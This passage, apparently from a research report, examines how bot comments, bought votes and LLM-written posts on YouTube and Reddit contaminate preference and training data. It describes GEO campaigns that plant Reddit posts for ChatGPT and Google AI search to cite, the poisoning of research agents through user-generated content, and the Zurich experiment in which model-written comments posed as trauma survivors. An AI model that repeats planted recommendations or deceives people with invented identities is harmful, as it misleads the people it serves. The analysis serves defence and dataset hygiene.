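The researchers then used the profiles to separate the bots from everyone else. A program visited the pages of the flagged commenters, about 2.5% of all commenters, and collected any links. The researchers discarded well-known websites and any domain that appeared only once, which left 74 domains. Fraud-prevention services identified 72 of these as scams. The researchers counted only accounts that advertised one of the 72 as bots, so the precision of 0.64 doesn't apply to the final list.

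That list had 1,134 bots, about one in every 11,000 commenters. They had commented on 14,380 videos, 31.73% of the total. The 18 most active bots commented on more of these videos than the least active 75% combined, and the busiest commented on 479. Na and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the method misses some bots, including any that write original comments. The sample consisted of very popular channels, and even within it the bots favoured those with more subscribers and comments, so 31.73% is not an estimate for YouTube as a whole.

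The bots chose comments that were already doing well. On average, the originals had 18.4 times as many likes as the average comment in the same section, and they had been up for 1.8 days. The originals averaged 707 likes, compared with 27 for the bots' copies. Even so, YouTube displayed the copy above the original in 9,650 cases. Na and colleagues describe this imprecisely as 21.2% of videos, but 9,650 is also about a fifth of the 44,207 groups in which they found an original with at least one bot copy. They don't report how many of the higher-placed copies also had more likes than the originals, and YouTube doesn't publish its ranking rules.

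Replies may help a copied comment rise in the ranking. In one romance-scam campaign, 60 of the 63 bots replied to one another's comments, a tactic the researchers call self-engagement. When a bot replied to another bot, its reply was the first under the comment 99.56% of the time, which suggests the replies were scheduled. The campaign reached 4,780 videos, and 1,210 of its comments appeared among the first 20 that YouTube loads. That ratio, about one comment for every four videos, was the highest among the ten campaigns with the most exposure.

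Na and colleagues conclude that self-engagement exploits YouTube's ranking. The comparison between campaigns fits that explanation but can't prove it. A smaller campaign without self-engagement got 137 comments into the first 20 on 756 videos, a rate of 18%, while another with 133 bots got none into the first 20. The campaigns must have differed in other ways that affected their ranking.

The bots' replies matter for training data whatever their effect on the ranking. A developer who treats friendly replies as approval would count these too, and they are hard to spot from their text. When the researchers compared embeddings, the bots' replies were slightly closer in meaning to the comment above them than real viewers' replies were.

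Many of the accounts also lasted for months. The researchers checked them every month from October 2022 to April 2023, and by the end YouTube had closed 544, or 48%. The 590 still open had a larger estimated audience per bot than the closed accounts. Anyone who copied YouTube's comments during those months would have collected text from hundreds of bots that YouTube later removed.

### Two scores for the same text

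The gap between 707 likes and 27 is a problem for anyone who wants to learn preferences from likes. The comments in each group meant nearly the same thing, so their wording can explain little of the 26-fold difference. A late copy misses many viewers, and some who see it have already read the original. The bots also picked comments that had already succeeded, which makes the average gap larger than it would be between a randomly chosen comment and its copy.

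A developer might use these likes to make preference pairs, some of which match a comment with its copy. If the copy is word for word the same, a reward model gives both the same score, so it learns nothing from the pair and the loss stays at about 0.69 however long training goes on. If the copy has an extra emoji, the model can reduce the loss, but only by learning that the emoji makes the comment worse.

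Pairs with a third comment can contradict each other. Say that an unrelated comment, X, has 200 likes. It loses to the original with 707 and beats the copy with 27. Let d be the reward model's score for the copied text minus its score for X. Together, the two pairs add this much to the training loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(d) − ln sigmoid(−d)

The sum is smallest when d is 0, which means the model rates the copied text and X as equally good. Without the copy, training would have raised d to reflect the viewers' clear preference for the original. The copy cancels that preference even if all 27 of its likes came from real viewers.

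This is a calculation about how the training formula handles copies, and Na and colleagues did not train a reward model to test it. The vote datasets described earlier also come from other sites. SHP's timing rule would exclude a pair made from an original and a less popular copy, but it would mark the copy as preferred if the copy scored higher. On Reddit, a bot can also post the copy in a different thread, where it doesn't compete with the original and may well end up with the higher score.

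### People who vote for a few cents

People can do much of this work without a bot. For *A black market for upvotes and likes*, Héder (2018) studied Microworkers, a website where clients pay people small sums for short online tasks. From February 2016 to February 2017, Héder checked the site several times a day and sorted every public campaign by hand. The 7,426 campaigns contained 1,856,316 tasks, 89.7% of which involved promotion of some kind. The rest included data processing, software testing and academic surveys.

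Of the tasks, 207,811 were for likes and upvotes. These included 77,104 for upvotes on Reddit, which cost less than $5,500 in total, or about 7 cents each. A typical job required the worker to open a page, click the button and send proof. A developer who removed only automated accounts would keep these false votes.

Clients also paid people to copy comments. One offered 12 cents for pasting three comments from a supplied text, while another offered 30 cents for writing three YouTube comments. The largest comment campaign asked for more than 63,000 YouTube comments. Other clients paid workers to open new accounts and hand over the passwords, including one who wanted 2,290 YouTube accounts. So a person may have been paid ten cents to open an account that a program later controls.

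Héder counted the tasks that clients posted, not the votes that reached the target sites. The count also leaves out invitation-only campaigns and all other websites of this kind, and it is almost ten years old, so it can't show how large the trade is today or what share of all votes is false. It does show that clients could order votes in bulk from ordinary people, and that they wanted to raise scores. Héder saw no campaigns for downvotes, although downvotes are rarer than upvotes and each one would have counted for more. Héder judged that several thousand extra likes hardly matter to a celebrity, but that a few hundred can make a big difference in a specialised subreddit.

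Some of these upvotes may have affected GPT-2, because workers were casting them while Reddit users were posting the links that went into its training data, WebText. If all 77,104 upvotes had gone to links that needed exactly two more to reach WebText's karma threshold, they would have qualified about 38,500 links, less than 0.1% of the 45 million that OpenAI collected. The true number must be much lower, since no client was trying to spread votes that thinly.

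### Comments written by language models

Because the bots copied comments, Na and colleagues could find them by looking for groups of similar texts. They expected scammers to switch to language models, which can write a new comment for every video and so leave no such groups to find.

By 2024, a service called ReplyGuy was offering machine-written product mentions on Reddit. According to 404 Media, a customer entered a company name and web address, and the service suggested keywords to find suitable conversations. It then posted replies that mentioned the product, such as a long comment about a debt consolidation programme, normally from its own pool of accounts. ReplyGuy's advertising promised that many replies would get "lots of upvotes", but Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's creator had shown as examples. A Reddit spokesperson said that the company would treat such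 activity as spam or content manipulation. ReplyGuy also told customers to think of a reply as an investment because it would stay online for a long time. The longer a reply stays up, the more likely someone building a dataset is to copy it.

An experiment conducted without Reddit users' consent gives better evidence of how readers vote on machine-written comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted such comments on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost 4 million users, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which makes it an unusually specific signal of approval.

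The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the method. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** language models wrote a reply after seeing only the post.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's history.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, trained on older comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

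The system produced 16 drafts for each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, so the results cover only 478. The community-aligned condition was a small test of training on approval signals. Its lower rate may not be due to training on deltas, because the other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

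The accounts also collected more than 10,000 comment karma. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the experiment produced 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, so the average was at least 5.6 karma per comment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them, and found a median length of 1,443 characters.

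*Dolma* set minimums of 3 points and 500 characters for Reddit comments. A comment from the experiment with average karma and median length would meet both, but a few popular comments may have earned much of the karma, so many others could have scored below 3 points. *Dolma* predates the experiment's comments, so it contains none of them.

According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. The votes were therefore probably sincere, but readers were often voting on invented personal experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), citing the moderators' announcement, reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments contained a first-person claim to some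 identity, and 67% contained either such a claim or a reference to the identity of the person being answered.

Someone who upvotes a survivor's story is responding to the experience as well as the argument. A reward model trained on that upvote has only the text as input, and could learn that invented personal experience makes a reply better. This weakens the case for using genuine votes on undisclosed machine text, because those votes can depend on a false belief about who was speaking.

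The moderators told the community about the Zurich experiment in April 2025. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment until after it was over, and banned the accounts. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit's content, though nobody has shown that the Zurich comments were used to train a model under that agreement.

The experiment shows that machine-written comments can do well on Reddit, but not that they have become common there. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on 223,775 comments from 149 communities. By one detector's estimate, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. The second detector showed essentially no difference. Because the study compares two groups of communities, it would miss a rise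 that affected both equally.

### Posts written for chatbots to repeat

By 2026, marketers had another reason to post on Reddit, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often cite it when they look up web pages to answer questions. Marketers call trying to influence these answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. If a chatbot repeats a planted recommendation, it can reach many people even when few have read the original post.

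Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported in June that companies selling peptides had been spamming r/biohackers, a subreddit about improving health and performance, to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* describes the pattern that moderators noticed. Someone posts a vague question that draws a strong response, and mentions of a brand then appear in the discussion as if by chance. Much of that response may come from real users, whose comments and votes make the planted thread look more genuine.

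In *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a July 2026 Bloomberg story in The Star, marketer Shanzila Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. Her start-up, ReachLLM, works to get brands cited in AI answers. Reddit was by then catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, and had already removed some of the agency's posts. Ahmed's response was to keep posting, so that newer posts would replace any that Reddit removed.

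*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment in which OtterlyAI, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, ran four subreddits of its own. They had 240 posts and 1,485 subscribers, and by the company's count AI services cited them 474 times. The company admits that it "injected the engagement", and Reddit removed all four subreddits for content manipulation. OtterlyAI sells such citation counts, and without a comparison group it is unclear how much the artificial engagement contributed to this one.

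Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that AI research tools repeatedly rely on a small number of pages that anyone can add to, and moderators of some supplement subreddits reported real attempts to exploit this.

All of these cases concern what a chatbot finds when it searches, which is separate from what it learned in training. A planted post can affect an answer the day after it appears, without changing the model. The effect also ends when the post is removed. Tousseyn writes that the AI citations disappeared along with the four subreddits. But OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, and any developer who copied those subreddits during the 60 days may still have the 240 posts.

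## How common are false votes and bot comments?

Outsiders can count bot comments because the text and account names are public. False votes are much harder to count because Reddit and YouTube show vote totals without naming the voters. GitHub shows who gave each star, and researchers have counted about six million suspected fake stars there. For most other sites, the only direct counts of false votes come from the companies that cancel them.

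The published figures run from a few in a million to more than a third, largely because they count different things.

### Accounts, comments and pages

The YouTube bots that Na and colleagues found copying popular comments made up about 0.009% of commenters, but they had commented on nearly a third of the videos. The share of videos is much larger because one account can comment on hundreds of videos, and a video counts as affected if it has a single bot comment.

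A developer who collects every comment from a site needs to know what share of them come from bots. The share of pages affected by bots matters more if the developer collects only the top few comments from each page, because bots try to get their comments to the top.

*Like, Comment, Get Scammed* (Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis, 2024) counted scam comments on YouTube. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used detectors to estimate how much text on Reddit and other sites came from language models. Reddit publishes figures on cancelled votes, which PPC Land (2026) reported, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes the share of views that went to spam.

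| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues, August 2022 | YouTube accounts that commented | 0.009% were copying bots |
| Na and colleagues, August 2022 | YouTube videos | 31.7% had a comment from such a bot |
| Li and colleagues, October 2022 to March 2023 | YouTube comments on 20 channels | 2.34% were scams |
| Sun and colleagues, August 2023 | Quora answers | 38.95% flagged as AI-written, the peak |
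| Sun and colleagues, July 2024 | Reddit comments | 2.45% flagged as AI-written |
| La Cava and colleagues, 2022 to 2024 | Long Reddit comments, by subreddit and month | At most 8.46% flagged as AI-written |
| Reddit, via PPC Land, June 2026 | Votes | Nearly 2 million cancelled a day, share unknown |
| Snap, July to December 2025 | Views | 0.00058% were of spam |

Li and colleagues copied the comments on their 20 channels every hour for six months, so their data includes comments that somebody later deleted. They then used three filters. The first detected phone numbers, typical scam words and lookalike letters, which scammers use to get words such as "WhatsApp" past YouTube's keyword checks. The second compared profile pictures to find accounts posing as the channel's owner. The third detected staged conversations, in which several accounts reply to one another within seconds and recommend,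 for instance, a financial adviser on Telegram.

The filters found 206,306 scam comments from 10,541 accounts, which was 2.34% of the 8,801,224 comments checked. That rate is not an estimate for YouTube as a whole. The researchers chose popular channels, and they took half of them from finance because they expected scammers to prefer an audience interested in money. They added two channels on each of five other subjects that they thought less attractive to scammers.

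The finance channels averaged 14,807 scam comments each. The two cooking channels averaged almost as many, 14,636, while the two gambling channels averaged only 152. These are counts, so a channel with more comments can have more scams, and with two channels per subject, one busy channel could account for most of a subject's total. Still, the cooking channels show that a channel's subject is a poor predictor of how much spam it gets.

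The counts by Na and colleagues and by Li and colleagues come from the same site and almost the same period, but they probably overlap very little, because the copying bots kept their advertising on their profile pages, while Li and colleagues mostly searched for contact details in the comments. Neither group counted false likes.

### Votes that Reddit cancels

On June 16, 2026, Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wrote that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day. According to PPC Land, Reddit had never published this figure before.

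The figure counts only the votes that Reddit caught, so an increase could reflect more cheating or better detection. PPC Land describes the revoked votes as coming from inauthentic accounts, so the figure might not include upvotes that a real person sells from a personal account. Social Media Today calls the revoked votes "post votes", so the figure may not cover votes on comments either.

To express 2 million as a share of all votes, we need the total number of votes, and recent totals are hard to find. Reddit's transparency post for July to December 2025 gives the number of posts and comments (2.2 billion) but not the number of votes. Its yearly recaps for 2021 and 2022 did include upvotes. *Reddit's recap celebrates the most popular posts of 2022* (Knight, 2022) reports more than 24 billion upvotes from the start of that year to November 20, or about 74 million a day. For 2021, B&T (2021)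 gives nearly 46 billion up to November 9, or about 147 million a day.

Voting probably didn't fall by half in 2022, because posts and comments both increased. Reddit may have changed what it counts as an upvote. Two million canceled votes a day would equal 2.7% of daily upvotes at the 2022 rate and 1.4% at the 2021 rate. Reddit has also grown, from about 9 million posts and comments a day in 2022 to about 12 million in late 2025. If voting grew at the same pace, the shares would be about 2% and 1%. So Reddit perhaps cancels one or two votes for every hundred upvotes, but this estimate relies on old totals that don't agree with each other.

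People buy votes for particular posts, so most posts probably have no false votes and a small number have a lot, even if the average is 1 or 2%.

Outsiders rarely know how many false accounts Reddit misses, but the Zurich researchers who secretly posted machine-written comments on r/ChangeMyView could count their own. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, which hid those accounts' posts from everyone else, and the other 13 carried on. This 62% catch rate comes from one small group of commenting accounts, run by academics before Reddit introduced its 2026 systems. The rate could be quite different for accounts that only vote, because they leave no text to examine.

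In a post on July 6, 2026, Reddit said it was catching 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. That is roughly 0.2% of everything users posted daily in late 2025. Reddit had said in the spring that it removed 100,000 automated accounts a day, according to PPC Land, which works out to four accounts for each piece of spam. The most likely explanation is that Reddit closes most of these accounts before they post anything, since it says it checks new accounts as soon as they are created. The number of removed accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much bot text ends up on the site.

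The total number of removals, by contrast, overstates how common bot comments are. Moderators, administrators and the users themselves took down 154 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, equal to about 7% of the number posted. Many of these removals had nothing to do with bots. Moderators removed 81 million of the items, some of them only because they were off-topic or badly formatted.

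Press reports of the July post disagree about which period the fall in spam is measured against. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) says that users saw 20% less spam in January to March 2026 than in the previous three months, while Social Media Today says the fall was from a year earlier. Engadget's version is more likely to be right because it names the months. If so, some of the fall may have come from advertisers posting less after the Christmas shopping season.

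Other companies' figures are no easier to compare. Google originally reported that YouTube had removed 842.8 million comments in July to September 2023, but it revised the figure in May 2024 because of bugs in its reporting system, according to its log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Snap's figure of 0.00058% means that about six in every million views were of spam. Google counts removed comments while Snap measures views, so a removed spam comment that nobody had seen would affect only Google's figure.

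### How much of the text is machine-written?

Researchers often estimate the amount of machine-written text because they can run a detector on public comments without knowing anything about the accounts, but this estimate is not a count of bots.

Sun and colleagues trained their detector on about 29 million machine-written texts and 14 million human ones, including posts from the sites they planned to study. The detector classified 97.9% of a test set correctly. They then ran it on about 2.4 million articles from the blogging site Medium, answers from Quora and comments from Reddit, all posted since January 2022.

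The share of texts flagged as machine-written rose on Medium, Quora and Reddit after ChatGPT's release. On Medium it rose from 1.77% in January 2022 to 37.03% in October 2024. On Quora it rose from 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by the autumn of 2024. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora users tried Poe, the site's own chatbot service, and found it disappointing. On Reddit the share rose only from 1.31% to 2.45% by July 2024.

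Some of the flagged text may have started as a person's writing. The detector's training examples of machine text included human posts that a language model had polished, so it may flag an answer that someone wrote and then asked ChatGPT to tidy up the English. The facts and opinions in such an answer are still that person's, but the wording is no longer a good sample of how people write.

Sun and colleagues flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments, but most of those flags could have been mistakes, because the detector also flagged 1.70% of 53,321 Reddit comments known to be human.

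### Five humans for every bot

Suppose that 1% of accounts on a site are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts, there are 100 bots and 9,900 humans. The detector flags 95 of the bots, but it also flags 5% of the humans, or 495 people. Only about 16% of the flagged accounts are therefore bots.

This is called the base-rate problem. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of humans, but there are so many humans that those it wrongly flags outnumber the bots. The problem gets worse as bots become rarer. The copying bots on YouTube were about one in 11,000 commenters, and at that rate the same detector would flag about 580 humans for each bot. Na and colleagues avoided this by checking profiles for known scams before counting an account as a bot.

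The detector also gives a bad estimate of how common bots are. It flags 590 accounts out of 10,000, or 5.9%, when the true share is 1%. If its error rates are known, they can be used to correct the estimate. Let s be the share of bots that the detector flags, f the share of humans that it flags, and x the true share of bots. Then:

flagged share = s × x + f × (1 − x)

x = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

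In the example, x = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct.

The same formula works for the Reddit comments. If the detector catches 98% of machine-written comments, then x = (0.0245 − 0.0170) / (0.98 − 0.0170), or about 0.8%, and more than two thirds of the flagged comments would be human. The false positive rate f may be lower than 1.70%, because the detector flagged only about 1.30% of comments in the months before ChatGPT, when there was almost no machine text. If f is 1.30%, the true share is about 1.2%, and about half of the flagged comments would be human.

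Correcting for the detector's mistakes lowers Quora's peak only from 38.95% to 38.9%, because those mistakes are a tiny part of such a large share. The contrast between Quora and Reddit is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the increase on Reddit isn't. That increase would disappear if the detector's error rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2022, which could happen if people picked up some of ChatGPT's habits in their own writing.

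The harm from mistaken flags depends on how a developer uses the flags. Dropping every flagged Reddit comment would remove only 2.45% of the data, so losing some human comments may be acceptable. Banning the accounts that posted them would be much worse, since at least half of the flags could be wrong.

Detectors may also wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an OpenAI detector built for GPT-2 on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. The researchers acknowledge that some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. The detector is also old, and Sun and colleagues found that an OpenAI detector of the same kind was only 61.5% accurate on text from newer models. But if the gap is real, filtering a dataset with a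 detector like this would remove a larger share of autistic people's writing than of other people's.

### Two kinds of detector

La Cava and colleagues examined Reddit more closely, using a different kind of detector. They collected 38 million comments posted on 51 popular subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept only the 9 million comments that had at least 250 tokens, because detectors do better on longer texts. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 0.99.

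They found little machine text in most subreddits and a good deal in a few. The highest monthly share was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The share reached 6.33% in r/askscience but never went above 1.28% in r/politics. It was minimal in r/SuicideWatch, the source of the votes that Kim and colleagues trained on. About 2% of active users wrote all of the flagged comments, and typically only a minority of each user's comments were flagged. That looks more like people occasionally using a chatbot than accounts run entirely by software.

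These shares depend heavily on the threshold. La Cava and colleagues report that lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 doubles their estimate. They believe the real amount of machine text is higher than the strict estimate. This may well be true, but the detector classifies the comments added at 0.95 with less confidence, and some of them must be human.

Researchers disagree about which detectors to trust. La Cava and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training examples and measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. They argue that trained classifiers usually learn from news articles and essays and do poorly on casual conversation. Sun and colleagues trained their detector on social media posts, which answers part of that objection. In their comparison, statistical methods did badly, and DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, was right only 68.6% of the time.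 Their own detector had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same collection, but it was also 92.5% to 99.9% accurate on nine models missing from its training data.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, a newer study, gives another reason to doubt the Reddit peaks. It also used Fast-DetectGPT, which could reliably detect comments from only one of the language models tested, GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the highest peaks that La Cava and colleagues report are all from 2023. The comments in their study were longer, which makes detection easier, and the chatbots of 2023 may have been easier to recognise than the other models in the newer study. Even so, the peaks are weaker evidence than the precision of two decimal places suggests.

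The r/teenagers figure looks especially doubtful. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues read some of these comments and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to early text generators. Teenagers posting the same silly thing repeatedly would produce similar text, as the human "bots" did with their mushroom emojis.

Voters don't seem to penalise machine text on Reddit. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of comments flagged as machine text with those of unflagged comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. In 76 of them there was no consistent difference. In 25 of the remaining 26, the flagged comments scored higher. Ten of those 25 were in a relationship advice subreddit, where the average effect was 0.28. If there were no ties, an effect of that size would mean that a randomly chosen flagged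 comment scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 64% of the time.

A dataset that labels the higher-scoring comment as preferred would therefore have a larger share of machine text among its preferred comments than the subreddit has overall, even if no votes were false. La Cava and colleagues caution that they didn't match comments by topic or author popularity. Seven of the 25 cases also come from r/teenagers, where the flags are questionable.

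On Medium the result was the opposite. In a sample of 16,600 articles, Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles had an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for the others. Authors with few followers used more machine text, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because flagged articles also had fewer likes among authors with no more than 1,000 followers (49 compared with 79). Whether machine text gets more votes therefore seems to depend on the site, and perhaps on whether readers go there to follow an author or to find an answer.

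Both studies stop in 2024, so their figures are weak evidence about models released since then. More people use these newer models, and their output may be harder to detect.

Asking users what they suspect wouldn't show how common bots are. On the subreddit r/RealOrAI, people guess whether a piece of media is real or machine-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that the odds of the group wrongly calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The group grew more suspicious of both real and machine-made items. If Reddit users have become similarly suspicious, complaints about bots would increase even if the number of bots didn't.

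### Brand loyalty in the knife forums

Outsiders can also look for unusual behaviour without trying to decide who is a bot. In 2026, Peter Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, did this in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysing 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. Astroturfing is paid or organised praise that poses as the opinion of ordinary users. One seller was charging $9.99 for one such comment and $699.99 for a hundred, posted from what it called "real, aged accounts".

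Vijeh looked at threads where someone asked what to buy, because a planted recommendation would be most valuable there. Of the 987 accounts with at least ten comments, he picked the 5% that most persistently named a brand, giving extra weight to those that named the same one each time. These 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions in the buying threads.

To check whether that was a lot, Vijeh left every mention in place and shuffled the authors' names among them 1,000 times, so each account kept its number of mentions but in random threads. In the shuffled data, the 49 accounts wrote an average of 7.9% of the mentions in buying threads. The difference between this and the actual share is about 50 mentions. For one brand, the gap in percentages was much larger. These accounts wrote 31% of its mentions, compared with 8% expected by chance. But a single brand has fewer mentions,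 and the most extreme of several brands will always stand out partly through luck.

A paid campaign would produce this result, but so would enthusiasts. Someone who loves a particular knife maker will name it often and be drawn to threads where people ask for advice. Vijeh says the data shows concentration but can't show who paid for it.

Vijeh looked at the complete Reddit histories of these accounts. They were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 subreddits, about the same as a comparison group. This is evidence against a crude campaign with new accounts that only talk about knives, but weaker evidence against a careful campaign that used farmed accounts. Nobody else can check this part of the analysis because Vijeh has not published the usernames.

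Vijeh's program originally saved each thread shortly after it was posted, before most of the recommendations had arrived. The test found nothing in those 21,673 comments, where brand-loyal accounts wrote 7.6% of the mentions and chance predicted 7.1%. The difference appeared only after the program went back to 3,607 older posts and collected the later comments. A developer who copies threads within hours of posting would also miss those later comments.

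The knife data could not have revealed bought upvotes in any case, since it doesn't show who voted.

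## How far can a few false votes move a score?

A false upvote adds one to a score, and it can also lead to genuine votes. The site may move the item up the page, where more people see it and vote. The higher score may also change how those people vote. If the site later cancels the false vote, the genuine votes that followed will remain, because they came from ordinary accounts.

### Why the first votes count most

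Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that Reddit used in 2014 to order the posts within a subreddit:

hot score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

The post with the highest hot score comes first. A new post starts with a net score of 1, and one more upvote raises the logarithm of that score from 0 to 0.30. This offsets 226 minutes of aging, or almost four hours. For a post with a score of 100, one more upvote offsets about three minutes.

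To see how much position matters, Stoddard studied Hacker News, a similar site for technology stories. He selected stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Some started on the first page and others on the second or third, depending on which other stories were popular at the time. Those that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Few readers go past the first page, so a story that just misses it has little chance to collect votes.

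### Random votes on comments

Good comments attract both early and later votes, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that early votes cause later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), avoided this problem by casting votes at random. They ran their experiment for five months on a news site that works much like Reddit. Aral told MIT News that they couldn't name the site for legal reasons.

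The experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 95,290 of these were a control group that received no artificial vote. The other 5,991 each received one artificial upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared.

The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Downvotes had no such lasting effect, because later voters largely corrected them. The upvote's effect varied with the topic and with whether the viewer and the commenter were friends or enemies. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting.

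The site listed comments by time, so an upvote couldn't move a comment to a better position. The 25% therefore comes from people's reactions to the displayed score. On a site that also ranks by score, the same vote could have a larger effect.

### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, which does rank by score. Between September 2013 and January 2014 their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour and recorded the post's score four days later. This gave them 93,019 posts. A second program did the same for 96,486 new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. (The paper's introduction gives a higher number of comments, 128,316.)

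Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote before comparing the scores. The table therefore shows what would have remained if Reddit had found and cancelled the false vote.

| Artificial vote | Average final score, against control | Chance of a very high score, against control |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | 11.02% higher | 24.6% higher |
| Downvote on a post | 5.15% lower | No clear change |
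| Upvote on a comment | No significant change | Little change |
| Downvote on a comment | 37.4% lower | 46.6% lower |

For posts, a very high score means at least 2,000. Few posts reach that score, so the 24.6% is an increase in a small probability.

The artificial votes also changed most posts' scores less than the averages suggest. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the same posts, reports that the median final score was 2 with or without the artificial upvote. An artificial downvote lowered it to 1. A typical false upvote on Reddit therefore led to no others, though a few posts gained a lot.

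A few false votes can be enough to pass a filter with a low threshold. A link one vote short of WebText's threshold needed only that vote, and a buyer could supply it without persuading anyone. Herding matters more for rules that would be expensive to satisfy by buying every vote, such as the 15-point gap that Kim and colleagues required between comments.

The results for downvotes differ from those of Muchnik and colleagues, probably because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. One downvote on a new comment in a busy thread may be enough to hide it from readers who might have corrected the downvote. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, a downvoted comment stayed where it was.

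If so, someone who wants a comment to win could do better by downvoting its rivals. Glenski and Weninger call this reverse vote nudging. In a preference pair, a downvote on the rival changes the margin by one, as an upvote on the promoted comment does, but it may also reduce the rival's genuine votes. However, Héder saw no orders for downvotes on Microworkers.

On posts, a vote cast after an hour had almost as much effect as an immediate one, perhaps because most posts still had very few votes by then. On comments, the effect of an upvote had largely faded after an hour.

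The two programs cast about 129,000 votes in total. Glenski and Weninger checked periodically that Reddit had not blocked their accounts, and they are confident that it counted every vote. Favouring particular subreddits or authors is a common sign of vote spam, and they had avoided doing so. A paid campaign can't avoid it as easily, because it has to favour its client.

### Fifty accounts on a security forum

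Someone who buys votes would normally use more than one. Weninger said in a video quoted by SiliconANGLE (2016) that three to five votes are enough to have a sizable impact. That may well be true, but his experiments tested only single votes.

Researchers at the security consultancy Thinkst tried larger numbers. HITB's *Weapons of Mass Distraction*, the abstract of a 2014 conference talk, says many people suspected fake accounts of influencing online discussions, but there was little firm evidence. The researchers created such accounts on Reddit and other sites to test this. Vice reports that they easily pushed posts to the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. They had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than six million subscribers and far more activity, but they could still bury a post there, in one case reducing its score from 70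 to 30.

Thinkst had no control group, so we can't tell how many genuine votes its accounts attracted or prevented. The researchers operated 50 accounts on r/netsec. If they used about as many on r/worldnews, their own downvotes could explain the whole 40-point drop. They did, however, advise downvoting a post as soon as it appears, because a post that falls below the visibility threshold stops attracting genuine upvotes.

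The moderators of r/netsec identified only 20 of the 50 accounts. Thinkst told Reddit about the bugs it had found but forgot to tell the moderators, and apologised to them the following year. The moderators might never have learned about the other 30 accounts without that apology.

### Do the effects still hold?

These Reddit experiments are more than ten years old. Reddit has since changed how it ranks posts and now cancels nearly two million votes a day. Newer studies cover parts of the question, but none repeats the random-vote experiments on Reddit.

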